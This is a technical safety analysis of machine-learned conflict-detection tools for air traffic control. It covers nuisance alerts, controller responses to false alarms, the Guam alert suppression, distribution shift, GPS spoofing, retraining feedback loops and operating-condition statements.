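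If a tool estimates the probability of a conflict, an analyst can check its calibration by comparing the average estimate among the pairs that triggered alerts with the share of those alerts that were true. In a calibrated tool, the two are equal. If the estimates average 0.6 and only 28 per cent of the alerts are true, the tool is overestimating the danger. Here too, an alert for a conflict that a controller then resolved has to count as true.

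The following three loss scenarios for needless alerts continue the numbering from LS-5. All three can occur in some form in conventional probes, but in learned probes they arise differently and need different fixes.

### LS-6: A controller is already solving the conflict

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared 607 conflict alerts at American facilities with recordings of what the controllers said. The alerts came from the American equivalent of STCA, not from a conflict probe. Controllers responded to 394 of the aircraft involved, and in 67 per cent of those cases they responded before the alert appeared.

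A learned probe that meets C-2 will produce many such alerts, because C-2 requires it to assume that no controller will issue another clearance. In the constructed encounter, suppose B is climbing at 1,200 feet a minute and, one minute from now, the tactical controller tells its crew to stop at FL 340. A tool that receives clearances can drop the alert as soon as the controller enters the new level. For a tool that uses tracks alone, the data show an ordinary climb until B levels off, four minutes and ten seconds from now, so the alert stays on the display for more than three minutes after the controller has solved the problem.

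The earlier table of unsafe advisories has no entry for this case, so the analyst has to add one:

UA-11: The tool alerts for A and B when a controller has already given an instruction that will keep them apart. [H-1, H-3]

Nuisance alerts are linked to H-1 through CA-7, in which the tactical controller attends to the wrong pair of aircraft while another pair needs an instruction immediately. Allendoerfer and colleagues also note that an alert that sounds while a controller is speaking to the pilot can delay the instruction or cause an error in it.

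C-9: The tool must remove an alert at the first update after a controller enters a clearance that resolves the conflict, unless the aircraft's selected level shows that the crew has set something else. [UA-11]

The exception keeps C-9 consistent with C-3. Having the model predict the controller's intervention would remove more of these alerts, but predicting the intervention is the fault in LS-1.

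### LS-7: Random samples push a harmless pair over the threshold

Repeated updates give a tool many chances to detect a conflict, and just as many to raise a false alert. Take the tool from LS-4, which draws 50 new samples every three seconds and alerts when at least ten of them contain a conflict. One pair of aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of conflict under the model. By luck, the count will reach ten on about 2.5 per cent of updates. Over three minutes there are 60 updates, and the chance of at least one alert is

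$$1-(1-0.0245)^{60}\approx 0.77$$

A false alert rate per update is therefore a poor guide to what controllers see. If the tool alerts only when the threshold is crossed on two successive updates, the 77 per cent falls to between 3 and 4 per cent. This delays alerts by three seconds for a clear conflict and about ten seconds for a pair exactly at the threshold. Reusing the same random numbers also stops the flicker, but false alerts can then last for minutes, like the misses in LS-4.

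C-10: The centre must set the limit on false alerts per pair over the whole encounter, and testers must measure it with the tool updating as it does in service. [UA-9]

Brief alerts are common in conventional systems too. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that 31 per cent of en-route conflict alerts lasted one radar update, or 12 seconds at most. They estimate that a controller, crew and aircraft need at least 20 seconds in total to respond, so those alerts ended before any response could take effect.

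### LS-8: One traffic flow produces most of the false alerts

Suppose arrivals at one airport descend early to meet a height restriction and pass well below the traffic crossing their route. If most arrivals in the training data were at other airports and descended later, the model predicts a late descent through the crossing traffic's level. It will repeat this error for later arrivals.

An overall average hides such a cluster. If 40 of the day's 50 false alerts come from this flow, along with one of the 19 true alerts, then only one alert in 41 is true within the flow, compared with 18 out of 28 elsewhere. Controllers who work the flow will reasonably learn to dismiss its alerts, and may dismiss the true one too.

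Conventional alerts also form clusters like this. In Allendoerfer and colleagues' en-route data, 52 per cent of the aircraft involved in conflict alerts were on special flights, such as military exercises or training. Controllers and crews often arrange the movements of these flights in advance. They recommended that facilities regularly look for places where nuisance alerts concentrate and create suppression zones there. For a learned tool, correcting the prediction is better, because a suppression zone also blocks true alerts.

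C-11: The centre must count true and false alerts separately for each main traffic flow and aircraft type. [CA-11]

CA-11 is a new unsafe controller action, and the tool's advisory in it is sound:

CA-11: The planning controller does not pass on a conflict when the tool has correctly alerted and nobody else is dealing with it. [H-1]

The question is whether a history of needless alerts makes CA-11 more likely.

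### What controllers do with needless alerts

If each of the 50 false alerts takes 20 seconds to check, together they take up about 17 minutes of the day. The burden becomes serious when the alerts bunch together. If the 40 alerts from one flow all arrive during a two-hour traffic peak, a controller gets one every three minutes on average.

Allendoerfer and colleagues found that controllers made no visible response to 62 per cent of en-route conflict alerts, and estimated that as many as 87 per cent of alerts gave them no useful information. The higher figure also includes alerts where the controller had responded before the alert. It may be too high, since an alert can make a controller check a pair of aircraft and rightly decide to leave them alone, which no recording would show.

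Controllers took a median of 88 seconds to give an instruction when an alert came before any response, although there were only 23 such cases. That is long for a system that gives at most about two minutes' warning. Controllers could have become used to ignoring alerts, or they could have seen that there was time to wait. No operational errors were recorded, which favours the second explanation, but the sample was too small to be sure. Even with no errors in the 1,573 conflict alerts checked, the true error rate could be as high as about one in 500. Eleven accident investigations between 2002 and 2006 partly prompted the study. In these, American investigators concluded that controllers had not noticed an alert or had not acted on it properly.

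Some people silence the alerts. In the 1990s, investigators found that somebody at an American facility had muffled the speaker of a low-altitude alarm with paper and masking tape. At Semmerzake, the Belgian military control centre, controllers often switched off STCA at their own positions.

An extreme case comes from upper airspace in West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from 11 months and judged 313 false. Many controllers there may therefore never have seen a true alert. The full paper, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), warns that controllers may also come to distrust other alarms that use the same sound.

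### The dispute over "crying wolf"

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting when a tool alerts, from reliance, which is not acting when it is silent. In the constructed day, only 28 per cent of alerts are true, but the tool is right about all but one of the 9,931 pairs for which it is silent. A controller who reasoned from these figures alone would check each alert before acting and keep trusting the tool when it is silent. Studies have produced mixed results on whether people do this.

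Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid for detecting failures, and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught every failure but also gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

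| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, all failures (s) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Response time when the aid correctly sounded (s) | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The students with the false-alarm aid took four times as long to respond to true alarms as those with the perfect aid. They also tracked the target worse while the aid was silent, which suggests that they no longer trusted its silence, though it had never missed a failure. Misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. The difference between the two groups was clear on the gauge but not statistically significant in tracking.

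The students still confirmed 93 per cent of the true alarms. They slowed down to check the gauge and seldom ignored an alarm altogether, so the experiment is better evidence for delay than for CA-11.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes a second laboratory study, in which student pilots did a tracking task while an alert helped them watch for traffic conflicts. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less, as Dixon and colleagues' students had, but their tracking improved, whereas the other work of Dixon and colleagues' students had suffered. Perhaps the pilots had stopped giving the alerts much attention, while the students in the earlier study kept checking.

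The best field evidence suggests that frequent false alerts do not make controllers ignore true ones or respond to them more slowly. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts from five facilities. For each alert, they established whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took and whether separation was lost. They found that 47 per cent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert, as they did in Allendoerfer and colleagues' data.

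Wickens is an author of all three studies, so the disagreement is not between rival camps. Several differences between the settings could explain it:

- Controllers had a radar picture that they were already watching, and the alert was often late news to them. Dixon and colleagues' students had to work out a difficult reading each time.
- The students' delay was a little over a second. En-route radar in the American data updated every 12 seconds, so a delay of that size would not show up in the tracks.
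- The false alert rate varied between only five facilities. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the field study could easily have missed a moderate effect.
- Controllers have training, and rules that oblige them to assess every alert. The students had a small cash bonus.

Simulations with controllers fall between the two. In Rovira and Parasuraman's simulation, controllers still benefited from an aid that was wrong in a quarter of its alerts. But the share of wrong alerts was far larger in the constructed day, and an average benefit can hide slower responses to particular alerts.

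*Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) tested the FAA's conflict probe with eight controllers. A set-up error made the probe less reliable than planned in many runs, but the controllers still used it when it appeared on the tactical controller's display. With the probe on that display, they corrected poor altitude clearances in less than half the time they otherwise took. They called the many yellow alerts a nuisance and a distraction.

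Controllers also reported fewer nuisance alerts with an improved algorithm. But on the tactical display, the old version showed yellow alerts and the improved version did not, so any reduction there could be due to better predictions, the simpler display, or both. Analysts reviewing a trial of a learned tool should check for the same problem, because suppliers often change the model and the display together.

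On this evidence, false alerts probably slow responses, because people check before they act. Nobody has shown that false alerts make working controllers ignore true ones, and the field data are some evidence against it. But those data concern last-minute alerts about traffic that controllers had usually noticed. A conflict probe is supposed to find conflicts several minutes earlier, before anyone has noticed them. If controllers come to depend on it for that, they will be in a position more like that of the students, and the field result may not apply.

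### How centres have tuned short-term conflict alert

According to EUROCONTROL (2017), STCA is effective only if it gives enough warning time and keeps the number of nuisance alerts below a threshold that suits local needs. These conditions conflict, because longer warning times tend to bring more nuisance alerts. EUROCONTROL's earlier guidance (2009) notes that a centre may cap the warning time to limit nuisance alerts.

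*Optimisation of STCA for ATCC Semmerzake* (EUROCONTROL, 2009) describes a short-term conflict alert (STCA) system that predicted conflicts up to five minutes ahead, although surveillance data alone can generally support predictions of no more than two minutes. Military aircraft flew in formation and made tight turns close to civil routes. The tracking software sometimes split one aircraft into two tracks that appeared to conflict with each other. If one aircraft in a pair did not report its height, the system treated it as if it could be at any height and alerted on horizontal distance alone.

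The engineers replayed recorded tracks through a model of the system, so they could change one setting at a time and count the alerts. They tried shorter prediction times and smaller distances, and gave different regions different settings. They also wrote rules to recognise split tracks and formations. Even with display tools, the engineers sometimes could not tell split tracks from formations, so a rule of this kind could easily suppress alerts for the wrong pair. EUROCONTROL warns other centres not to copy the solutions without a similar analysis of their own. It also carried out a separate hazard assessment of the solutions.

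Better information can reduce nuisance alerts without this trade-off. SESAR added two values that aircraft transmit by Mode S to the data used by the STCA logic: the crew's selected level and the aircraft's turn rate. In trials, nuisance alerts fell, the rate of relevant alerts stayed the same or rose, and controllers trusted the system more. Warning times also improved in some cases. SESAR lists eleven countries that use the method, and another of its lists adds Ireland, Malta, Moldova and the Maastricht control centre.

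These results are encouraging, but the published summary does not give their size. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports a 15 per cent cut in false alerts for its separate prototype. In the constructed day, a cut of that size would raise the share of true alerts only from 28 to 31 per cent.

An STCA has to use the selected level with care. Suppose B is climbing at 1,200 feet a minute and its crew has correctly selected FL 340. An STCA that assumes the climb will continue will alert about two minutes before the predicted loss of separation, and the alert will be a nuisance if B levels off. A system that relies on the selected level will not alert. In the rare case that B flies through FL 340 and this system detects the error only when B is 300 feet too high, seven seconds remain before the aircraft lose separation, instead of about two minutes.

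### Guam and the cost of silencing alerts

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into high ground while approaching Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The FAA's radar facility there had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which alerts a controller when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. Investigators found that it could give alerts in almost none of Guam's airspace.

According to *GUAM ARTS-11A MSAW CHRONOLOGY* (1997), the facility had received numerous nuisance alerts, and the software's local settings were deliberately changed to eliminate them. The new settings, prepared in March 1993, limited the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring covers less than 4 per cent of the area within 55 nautical miles and none of the airspace near the runway.

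The NTSB, the American accident investigation board, named the crew's handling of the approach as the probable cause. The contributing factors included the FAA's inhibition of the warning and its inadequate management of the system. A working alert would have given the controller a chance to warn the crew, but nobody can know whether the crew would have reacted in time. The FAA's own account, *Boeing 747-300*, attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns".

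In STPA terms, the people who changed the settings replaced one type of unsafe advisory, needless alerts, with another, missing alerts. The change would have looked like a complete success to anyone who only counted nuisance alerts. A centre could make the same mistake if it judged a learned probe mainly by its false alerts.

C-12: Nobody may suppress alerts for an area, traffic flow or aircraft type until a replay of recorded and constructed conflicts has shown which true alerts the change would remove. [UA-1]

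Constructed conflicts are necessary because a recording from a quiet month may contain no conflicts in the affected area, so replaying it would show no harm.

How much suppression to allow is a matter of dispute. The NTSB recommended in 2000 that the FAA shrink the regions where it suppressed low-altitude warnings. Allendoerfer and colleagues argue that where nuisance alerts are very common, leaving them all on may be the greater risk. They propose a compromise that works like the snooze button on an alarm clock. A controller can silence an alert, but it returns if it lasts too long or the conflict becomes more urgent. In one of their examples, a silenced alert comes back when 45 seconds remain instead of 75. A conflict probe would need a much earlier limit:

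C-13: A suppressed alert must return while the controllers still have the time that C-1 and C-1.b require, if the conflict remains. [UA-1, UA-5]

At Guam, anyone who opened the settings could see the ring. Retraining can suppress a learned tool's alerts without leaving such a trace. Developers might collect the alerts that controllers dismissed, label them "no conflict" and train the next version on them. Many of those alerts would have been for real conflicts that a controller was already solving. The new version would learn not to alert on the kinds of conflict that controllers usually catch, and its false alert count would fall.

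C-14: Developers must not treat a dismissed alert as evidence that there was no conflict. They must work out whether the pair would have lost separation under the clearances in force when the alert appeared. [UA-1]

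## Tracing predictions that change silently with traffic conditions

The warning at Guam stopped working because people changed its settings, but a learned tool can lose alerts without anyone touching it if the traffic or incoming data no longer match its training recordings. This mismatch, called distribution shift, leads to missed, false and late alerts (UA-1, UA-3 and UA-5) in a tool that may have passed every acceptance test.

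### What can change

Let *X* stand for the predictor's inputs and *Y* for the path the aircraft then flies. Recorded traffic follows the joint distribution

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

Either factor can change, and so can the feed that delivers *X*:

- **Different inputs.** *P*(*X*) changes when an airline opens a route, a new aircraft type arrives or winter brings stronger winds. The training data then hold few examples of the new traffic, or none.
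- **A different relation between inputs and outcome.** *P*(*Y* | *X*) changes when the same inputs lead to a different path, for example because a new procedure makes arrivals descend later. The old examples are now misleading.
- **An altered feed.** The aircraft fly as before, but a software update or radio interference changes the data that reach the tool.

The same event can be classified differently depending on the tool. Hodgkin and colleagues' model receives the forecast wind, so unusually strong winds are new inputs for it. FlowATC, the San Francisco model, has no weather input, so strong winds change the relation between its inputs and the paths it has to predict, because aircraft with similar recent tracks now go on to fly different paths. The analyst therefore needs the tool's list of inputs before classifying a change. The classification affects the remedy. More recordings help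 with new inputs, but when the relation changes, developers also have to remove outdated recordings.

### Why nobody notices

Most predictors return a trajectory for any input, however unfamiliar. Hodgkin and colleagues group rarely seen airlines and origin airports under the label "other". A live tool built this way would put a new airline in that group and predict a climb typical of airlines that have little in common except being rare. The physics model would keep the climb within what the aircraft type can fly, so the controller would have no reason to doubt it.

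The error is rarely detectable from a single flight either. In a sample of 50 real climbs by the Boeing 737-800, Hodgkin and colleagues found that the time to reach FL 300 had a standard deviation of 55.5 seconds. If every climb took 30 seconds longer, the change in the average would reach twice its standard error after about 14 flights.

Overall averages can hide the problem completely. In a constructed example, a tool's average position error is 1 nautical mile for all traffic. A change then raises it to 3 miles for 5 per cent of flights. The new average is

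$$0.95\times1.0+0.05\times3.0=1.1\ \text{NM}$$

An increase of a tenth of a mile could easily be mistaken for the effect of a windy month. But if the affected flights mix freely with the rest, nearly 10 per cent of pairs include at least one of them. Suppose two aircraft flying at the same speed on tracks that cross at a right angle will pass 4 miles apart. If the tool places the aircraft that crosses second 1 mile too far back, it predicts a distance of 4.7 miles and still alerts. If the error is 3 miles, it predicts 6.1 miles and gives no alert.

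The tool's own confidence may not help. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) warn in *Forecasting the Past* that trajectory models can be confident and wrong in unfamiliar scenes. On their main test, existing methods for recognising such scenes did little better than chance. Their work concerns road traffic, so it is only supporting evidence for air traffic control.

The next three loss scenarios can occur while the model stays the same. LS-12 and LS-13 arise only when developers update it.

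### LS-9: The training data lack the present traffic

The 21.5 million aircraft reports that Petit and colleagues collected for FlowATC all date from 10 to 22 April 2026. They cover only one season's airline schedule and include no summer low cloud or winter storms, both of which affect how San Francisco's airport uses its runways. This is not a flaw in the study, which compared types of model and did not offer a tool for service. A larger network would not make up for the missing conditions. Going from 7.1 to 20.7 million parameters left the average best-of-20 error at about 307 metres, and Petit and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned what it could from 12 days of data.

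The proportions in the data matter as well as the amount. Near Daly City, just south of San Francisco, Petit and colleagues found 2,982 flights that shared an inbound path and then split up. Of these, 1,125 took the most common turn, 105 took the rarest and 322 went straight on. The model's samples divide among the branches roughly in proportion to past traffic. If most flights took the rarest turn in another month, a model that still gave that turn its April share of 3.5 per cent would omit it from about half of all sets of 20 samples. A controller looking at one of those sets would see only familiar routes and miss the one most flights were now taking.

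Predictions can miss even when traffic has not shifted. Petit and colleagues picked 40 test cases at random from the same 12 days, and in two of them the samples missed the actual outcome entirely. An analyst needs a baseline like this before attributing a miss to changed traffic.

In *ASCENT*, Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026) trained a two-minute predictor on flights within 5 km of the runway at a small airport near Pittsburgh that has no control tower. To measure its performance on traffic outside the training data, they tested it on recordings from a wider area around the same airport.

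| Training data | Test data | Average error, best of 5 predictions (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | Wider area | 0.64–0.69 |
| Within 5 km | Wider-area recordings, distant flights removed | 0.33–0.36 |
| Wider area | Within 5 km | 0.32–0.33 |

The error roughly doubled, but that figure is an average over near and distant flights. If half the test flights were distant, their average error would have been about 1 km, three times that of the near ones. Training on the wider area slightly reduced accuracy close to the runway, where a model trained only on flights within 5 km had an average error of 0.29 km. The wider data set extends the narrower one, so some flights may appear in both training and test data, which would make the errors within 5 km look too small.

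Season seemed to matter much less. Prutsch and colleagues trained on each half of the longer recording and tested on the other, and the average errors were 0.36 km and 0.32 km. But they built one half from the beginning and end of the recording and the other from the middle, partly to reduce seasonal bias, so this was a mild test of seasonal change. The size of these effects may not carry over to en-route traffic, because light aircraft near a small airport differ greatly from airliners in cruise.

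Prutsch and colleagues warn that their model needs further training before use at other airports, because it has learned features such as the runway's location. A version that isn't given the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the airport avoids this dependence, but its error at the end of the two minutes was 0.98 km, up from 0.60 km.

A centre that buys a predictor trained elsewhere can find out how much local data it needs with an experiment like the one in *Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025). The researchers train a model to generate landing trajectories from Zürich traffic, then adapt it using 0, 5, 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the training data from Dublin. They describe each path by its direction and ground speed instead of its coordinates, so that Zürich's geography does not carry over.

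C-15: Developers must train and test the tool on recordings that cover every season, runway direction, main traffic flow and aircraft type for which the centre will use it. [UA-1, UA-3, UA-5]

Hodgkin and colleagues' data come closer to C-15 than FlowATC's do. The researchers randomly selected five days from each month between May 2019 and April 2020. The data therefore cover every season once, but one year is not enough to measure how much one winter differs from the next.

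### LS-10: The same inputs now lead to a different path

Suppose that in the constructed encounter, flights by B's airline used to climb through these levels at 1,700 feet a minute, which would take B safely above A. Fuel becomes cheaper at the departure airport, so the airline starts loading enough for the return flight as well, making B 10 per cent heavier. If drag uses up three quarters of the thrust, as assumed earlier, B's climb rate falls to about 1,390 feet a minute, which is within the dangerous range. The airline, aircraft type, route and wind are unchanged, so a tool that relies on them still predicts 1,700 feet a minute and gives no alert until radar data show the slower climb.

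Hodgkin and colleagues' results suggest that learned tools are exposed to this kind of change. For the Boeing 737-800, the airline and the wind along the track were by far the most useful inputs for predicting airspeed. For thrust, the highest level of the climb mattered most, followed by inputs related to the route and destination. They attribute the influence of route and destination to the fuel load, which affects the aircraft's mass. The model isn't given the mass, so its predictions depend on airlines continuing to fuel their aircraft in the same way.

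Changes in procedure have a similar effect. FlowATC reproduces the shape of NIITE FOUR, a published departure from San Francisco, although its developers never gave it the chart. If the FAA moved that departure, a predictor trained only on tracks would keep generating the old route until somebody retrained it, whereas a conventional predictor would receive the new route in its next navigation data update.

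The collapse in air traffic in 2020 would have been a severe test for trajectory predictors, but there is little evidence on how they performed. datascience.aero's *Tips to re-train Machine Learning models using post-COVID-19 data* reports a noticeable decline in the performance of models that forecast demand, delays and the time aircraft spend on the runway. It says that models of aircraft behaviour, such as fuel consumption, should be less affected, but gives no measurements. This is only partly convincing for trajectory predictors, because half-empty aircraft are lighter and climb faster, and controllers with little traffic have less reason to interrupt a climb. Hodgkin and colleagues' data extend into April 2020, but they do not report that month's results separately.

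*Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (Tavares, 2021) used Brazilian flight and weather data to compare delay prediction models trained once with models retrained as conditions changed. Retraining improved recall, the share of delayed flights that the model identified, but made little difference to the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms. Schedules affect delays more than they affect climbs, so this is only indirect evidence that a trajectory predictor would need regular retraining.

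C-16: Before a new route, procedure or sector boundary takes effect, the centre must test the tool on simulated traffic that follows it. [UA-1, UA-3, UA-5]

C-16 covers only changes the centre hears about in advance. An airline has no duty to announce where it buys its fuel, so the centre can discover such a change only by comparing predictions with the paths aircraft fly.

### LS-11: The feed no longer shows where the aircraft are

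An ADS-B report contains the position that the aircraft's satellite-navigation receiver calculates. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver may be unable to calculate a position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver calculates a false position. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) describes a growing number of such attacks on aircraft.

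In the constructed encounter, suppose spoofing moves A's reported position 8 nautical miles back along its track. The tool then predicts that A and B will pass 5.7 miles apart and gives no alert, although they are due at the crossing point at the same time. Any shift of more than about 7.1 miles would suppress the alert. If interference moved both reported positions by the same amount in the same direction, the distance between them would still be correct. The danger is greatest when interference affects only one of the aircraft or affects the two differently.

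Sudden shifts in reported position are the easiest to detect. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) proposes a three-stage method for finding abrupt inconsistencies in reported positions, which radio interference with satellite navigation can cause. A false position that drifts slowly away from the true one may produce no abrupt jump.

Jamming can also interrupt predictions because of the tool's own data-cleaning rules. In FlowATC, a gap of more than two minutes starts a new flight segment, and the model then needs about 128 seconds of new positions before it can predict again. If a live tool used the same rules and lost B's signal for just over two minutes, starting now, it would make its next prediction about 24 seconds before the loss of separation.

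A tool that needed less history could make predictions much sooner. Petit and colleagues tested shorter histories by replacing the oldest positions in the input with copies of the earliest one they kept. With half the history, the error rose by less than 5 per cent, but with only two real positions it was 2.6 times as large. A tool could therefore resume about a minute after the signal returned, with little loss of accuracy. However, they tested this on ordinary flights, and the first reports after jamming may be less reliable.

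Radar and multilateration can check satellite-derived aircraft positions. In multilateration, several ground stations record when they receive the same transmission from an aircraft, and a central computer calculates its position from the time differences. *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) presents this as a defence against spoofing.

C-17: The tool must compare each satellite-derived position with one from radar or multilateration. If they disagree, it must use the independent position, and if it has no independent position, it must tell the controllers. [UA-1, UA-3]

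The tool should not simply stop checking an aircraft when the two positions disagree. That would repeat the weakness in EUROCONTROL's 2001 design, which suspended conflict detection for an aircraft that strayed from its predicted trajectory. Switching to a conventional probe would not help if it used the same false positions.

Ordinary software updates can also alter the feed. Suppose the centre installs new tracking software that smooths the radar data more heavily, so reported climb rates take 20 seconds longer to respond to a change. A model trained on the old data processes the delayed rates as if they were current, so it corrects its predictions late. The update may have passed all its tests, because it was meant to produce smoother tracks.

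Petit and colleagues found that halving the number of position reports increased FlowATC's average best-of-20 error by only 4.9 per cent, but they trained a separate model for each reporting rate. Their result therefore does not settle how much the error would increase if a centre changed its feed without retraining the model.

C-18: The centre must treat any change to its surveillance or flight data software as a change to the tool, and must replay recorded and constructed conflicts through both before the change takes effect. [UA-1, UA-3, UA-5]

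### LS-12: The next version learns from traffic that the tool has changed

Retraining, the natural remedy for LS-9 and LS-10, creates a feedback loop. Controllers act on the tool's alerts, the recorded tracks show the results, and developers train the next version on those tracks. In LS-1, a model learned from conflicts that controllers had found themselves. Here the tool's alerts prompt the interventions, so a version that works better leaves fewer unresolved conflicts for training the next one.

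Take 1,000 encounters in which B would lose separation from A if nobody acted. The numbers are invented:

1. Version 1 alerts for 950 of them, and controllers stop B at FL 340 each time. They find 30 of the other 50 unaided.
2. The recordings show B levelling off safely in 980 cases and losing separation in 20.
3. Developers train version 2 on these tracks. It estimates the probability of conflict at 2 per cent, far below its alert threshold of 20 per cent, and gives no alerts.
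4. Controllers have come to depend on the alerts and find only 600 of the next 1,000 conflicts in time.

Version 3's predictions depend on the other 400. If STCA prompts controllers to turn B in the last two minutes, most of the recordings show a turn instead of a loss of separation. Version 3 then learns to predict the turn, and the fault continues. If nobody intervened, version 3 would estimate the probability at 40 per cent and start alerting again, but only after 400 losses of separation. No centre would tolerate that many, and a rise in STCA alerts should reveal the problem much sooner.

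This loop is an inference from how developers train such models. The San Francisco, Swiss and British studies could not have observed it, because no controllers were using their predictors. Research on road traffic supports the first part of the argument. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, found that most recorded traffic scenes look harmless, partly because drivers brake or steer early. They recalculated each scene as if a driver had stayed in lane at constant speed, which revealed risks that were not visible in the recording. They then used the riskiest scenes as a separate test. The equivalent in air traffic control is to recalculate B's path as if the controller had not changed its clearance.

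Cutting each training track at the next clearance to meet C-2 removes most of the feedback loop's effect, but some bias remains. Early alerts lead controllers to stop slow climbs sooner, so the shortened tracks contain fewer and fewer slow climbs through the higher levels. Climbs at quiet times, with no crossing traffic, can fill part of this gap, but they may be unrepresentative if, for example, most night flights carry freight.

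C-19: Developers must store the tool's advisories and the controllers' clearances with every recorded flight. They must test each new version on conflicts that controllers solved after an alert from an earlier version, with the solution removed. [UA-1]

### LS-13: An update improves the average but makes one flow worse

Suppose a new version raises the error from 1 to 3 nautical miles for 5 per cent of flights, as in the earlier example, but reduces it from 1.0 to 0.89 for the rest. The overall average falls to just under 1.0. The supplier can truthfully report an improvement, although the controllers who handle the affected flow now get much worse predictions.

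A new model version can also change the alerts even if its predicted trajectories are no less accurate. If the old version gave a pair of aircraft a conflict probability of 0.25 and the new one gives it 0.18, the pair no longer triggers an alert at an unchanged threshold of 0.2. The new estimate may be better calibrated, but someone still has to decide whether controllers should lose that alert.

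Even retraining on the same data can change which conflicts a tool misses, because training starts from random numbers. Petit and colleagues trained each model once and did not measure this variation. A developer can measure it by training several copies and comparing the conflicts each one misses. If the missed conflicts differ widely, the developer can infer little about one copy from testing another.

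C-20: The centre must not put a new version into service if, in any main traffic flow or aircraft type, it misses more conflicts or detects them later than the present version by more than a limit set in advance. [UA-1, UA-5]

C-20 needs enough conflicts in each flow for a meaningful comparison, and the centre will have to construct most of the conflicts for rare aircraft types. The centre should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall, because some faults will appear only in service.

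### The statement of operating conditions

All five scenarios raise the question of under which conditions the tool's test results still apply. Aviation guidance addresses this with an operational design domain, which Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, describes as the operating conditions under which the learned part of a system must work as expected. The same definition guides the choice of training data, so each condition it includes should have matching recordings in that data.

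The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants what the boundaries of this domain are, what the system should not be used for, and how they will detect changes in the data after deployment. EASA's 2024 guidance includes a learned predictor of climb and descent rates among its worked examples, but EASA describes the guidance as neither definitive nor detailed. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications on AI trustworthiness.

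A statement for the constructed sector might contain the following entries, all invented:

| Subject | Conditions for use |
|---|---|
| Task | Finding conflicts three to ten minutes ahead. Not for choosing climb rates or setting sector capacity. |
| Airspace | This sector, FL 245 to FL 410, with the routes and procedures in force on a stated date. |
| Aircraft | Types with at least 1,000 recorded climbs. No formations, test flights or aircraft in an emergency. |
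| Weather | Forecast winds up to 130 knots. No storms that make crews leave their routes. |
| Data | A radar or multilateration position at least every six seconds, and every clearance entered. |
| Software | Named versions of the model, the tracking software and the flight data system. |

Each entry must be something a person or a program can check. "Normal weather" is too vague, because two supervisors could disagree about it. Combinations of conditions also need attention, because a flight can meet every entry and still be unlike anything in the training data. For example, the data may include many flights in strong winds and many flights by heavy aircraft, but hardly any by heavy aircraft in strong winds.

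C-21: The centre must keep a written statement of the conditions in which it may use the tool, supported by test results for each condition, and must review it before every change covered by C-16, C-18 or C-20. [UA-1, UA-3, UA-5]

C-22: When an aircraft or the traffic as a whole falls outside the statement, the tool must tell the controllers which pairs it is no longer checking reliably. [UA-1]

A stricter statement makes the tool safer to trust but less useful. If the statement contains ten conditions and each independently excludes 1 per cent of aircraft, about 10 per cent of aircraft fall outside it, and about 18 per cent of pairs include at least one of those aircraft. Controllers would have to know which pairs these were and check them for conflicts another way.

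## Setting requirements for the display of confidence

A tool that calculates conflict probabilities could show them to controllers, who might then treat uncertain predictions with more care. This works only if the probabilities reflect that uncertainty. In LS-5, where a threshold removes the aircraft pair, showing probabilities below the threshold would make the pair visible again. In LS-3 and LS-4, a display can help if the tool predicts several distinct paths and draws enough samples to include the dangerous one. In LS-7, a display could show that an alert is based on a borderline estimate.

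Displaying the tool's confidence cannot reveal errors that the tool makes with high confidence. A tool that has learned from traffic in which controllers prevented the conflicts (LS-1), has the wrong clearance (LS-2) or uses outdated climb rates (LS-10) can assign a near-zero probability to a real conflict. Showing high confidence beside such a prediction would make it more dangerous.

### One prediction with two different spreads

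In the constructed encounter, B loses separation from A if its average climb rate is between 914 and 1,546 feet a minute. Suppose the tool's estimate of that rate is a bell curve centred on 1,800 with a standard deviation of 250. The conflict probability is the area between the two limits:

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1546-1800}{250}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{914-1800}{250}\right)\approx 0.15$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With a standard deviation of 100, the same calculation gives 0.006. At an alert threshold of 10 per cent, the first tool alerts and the second does not, although both give 1,800 as the most likely rate. If climb rates really have a standard deviation of 250, the second tool is overconfident, and about 15 in every 100 such encounters end in a loss of separation without an alert.

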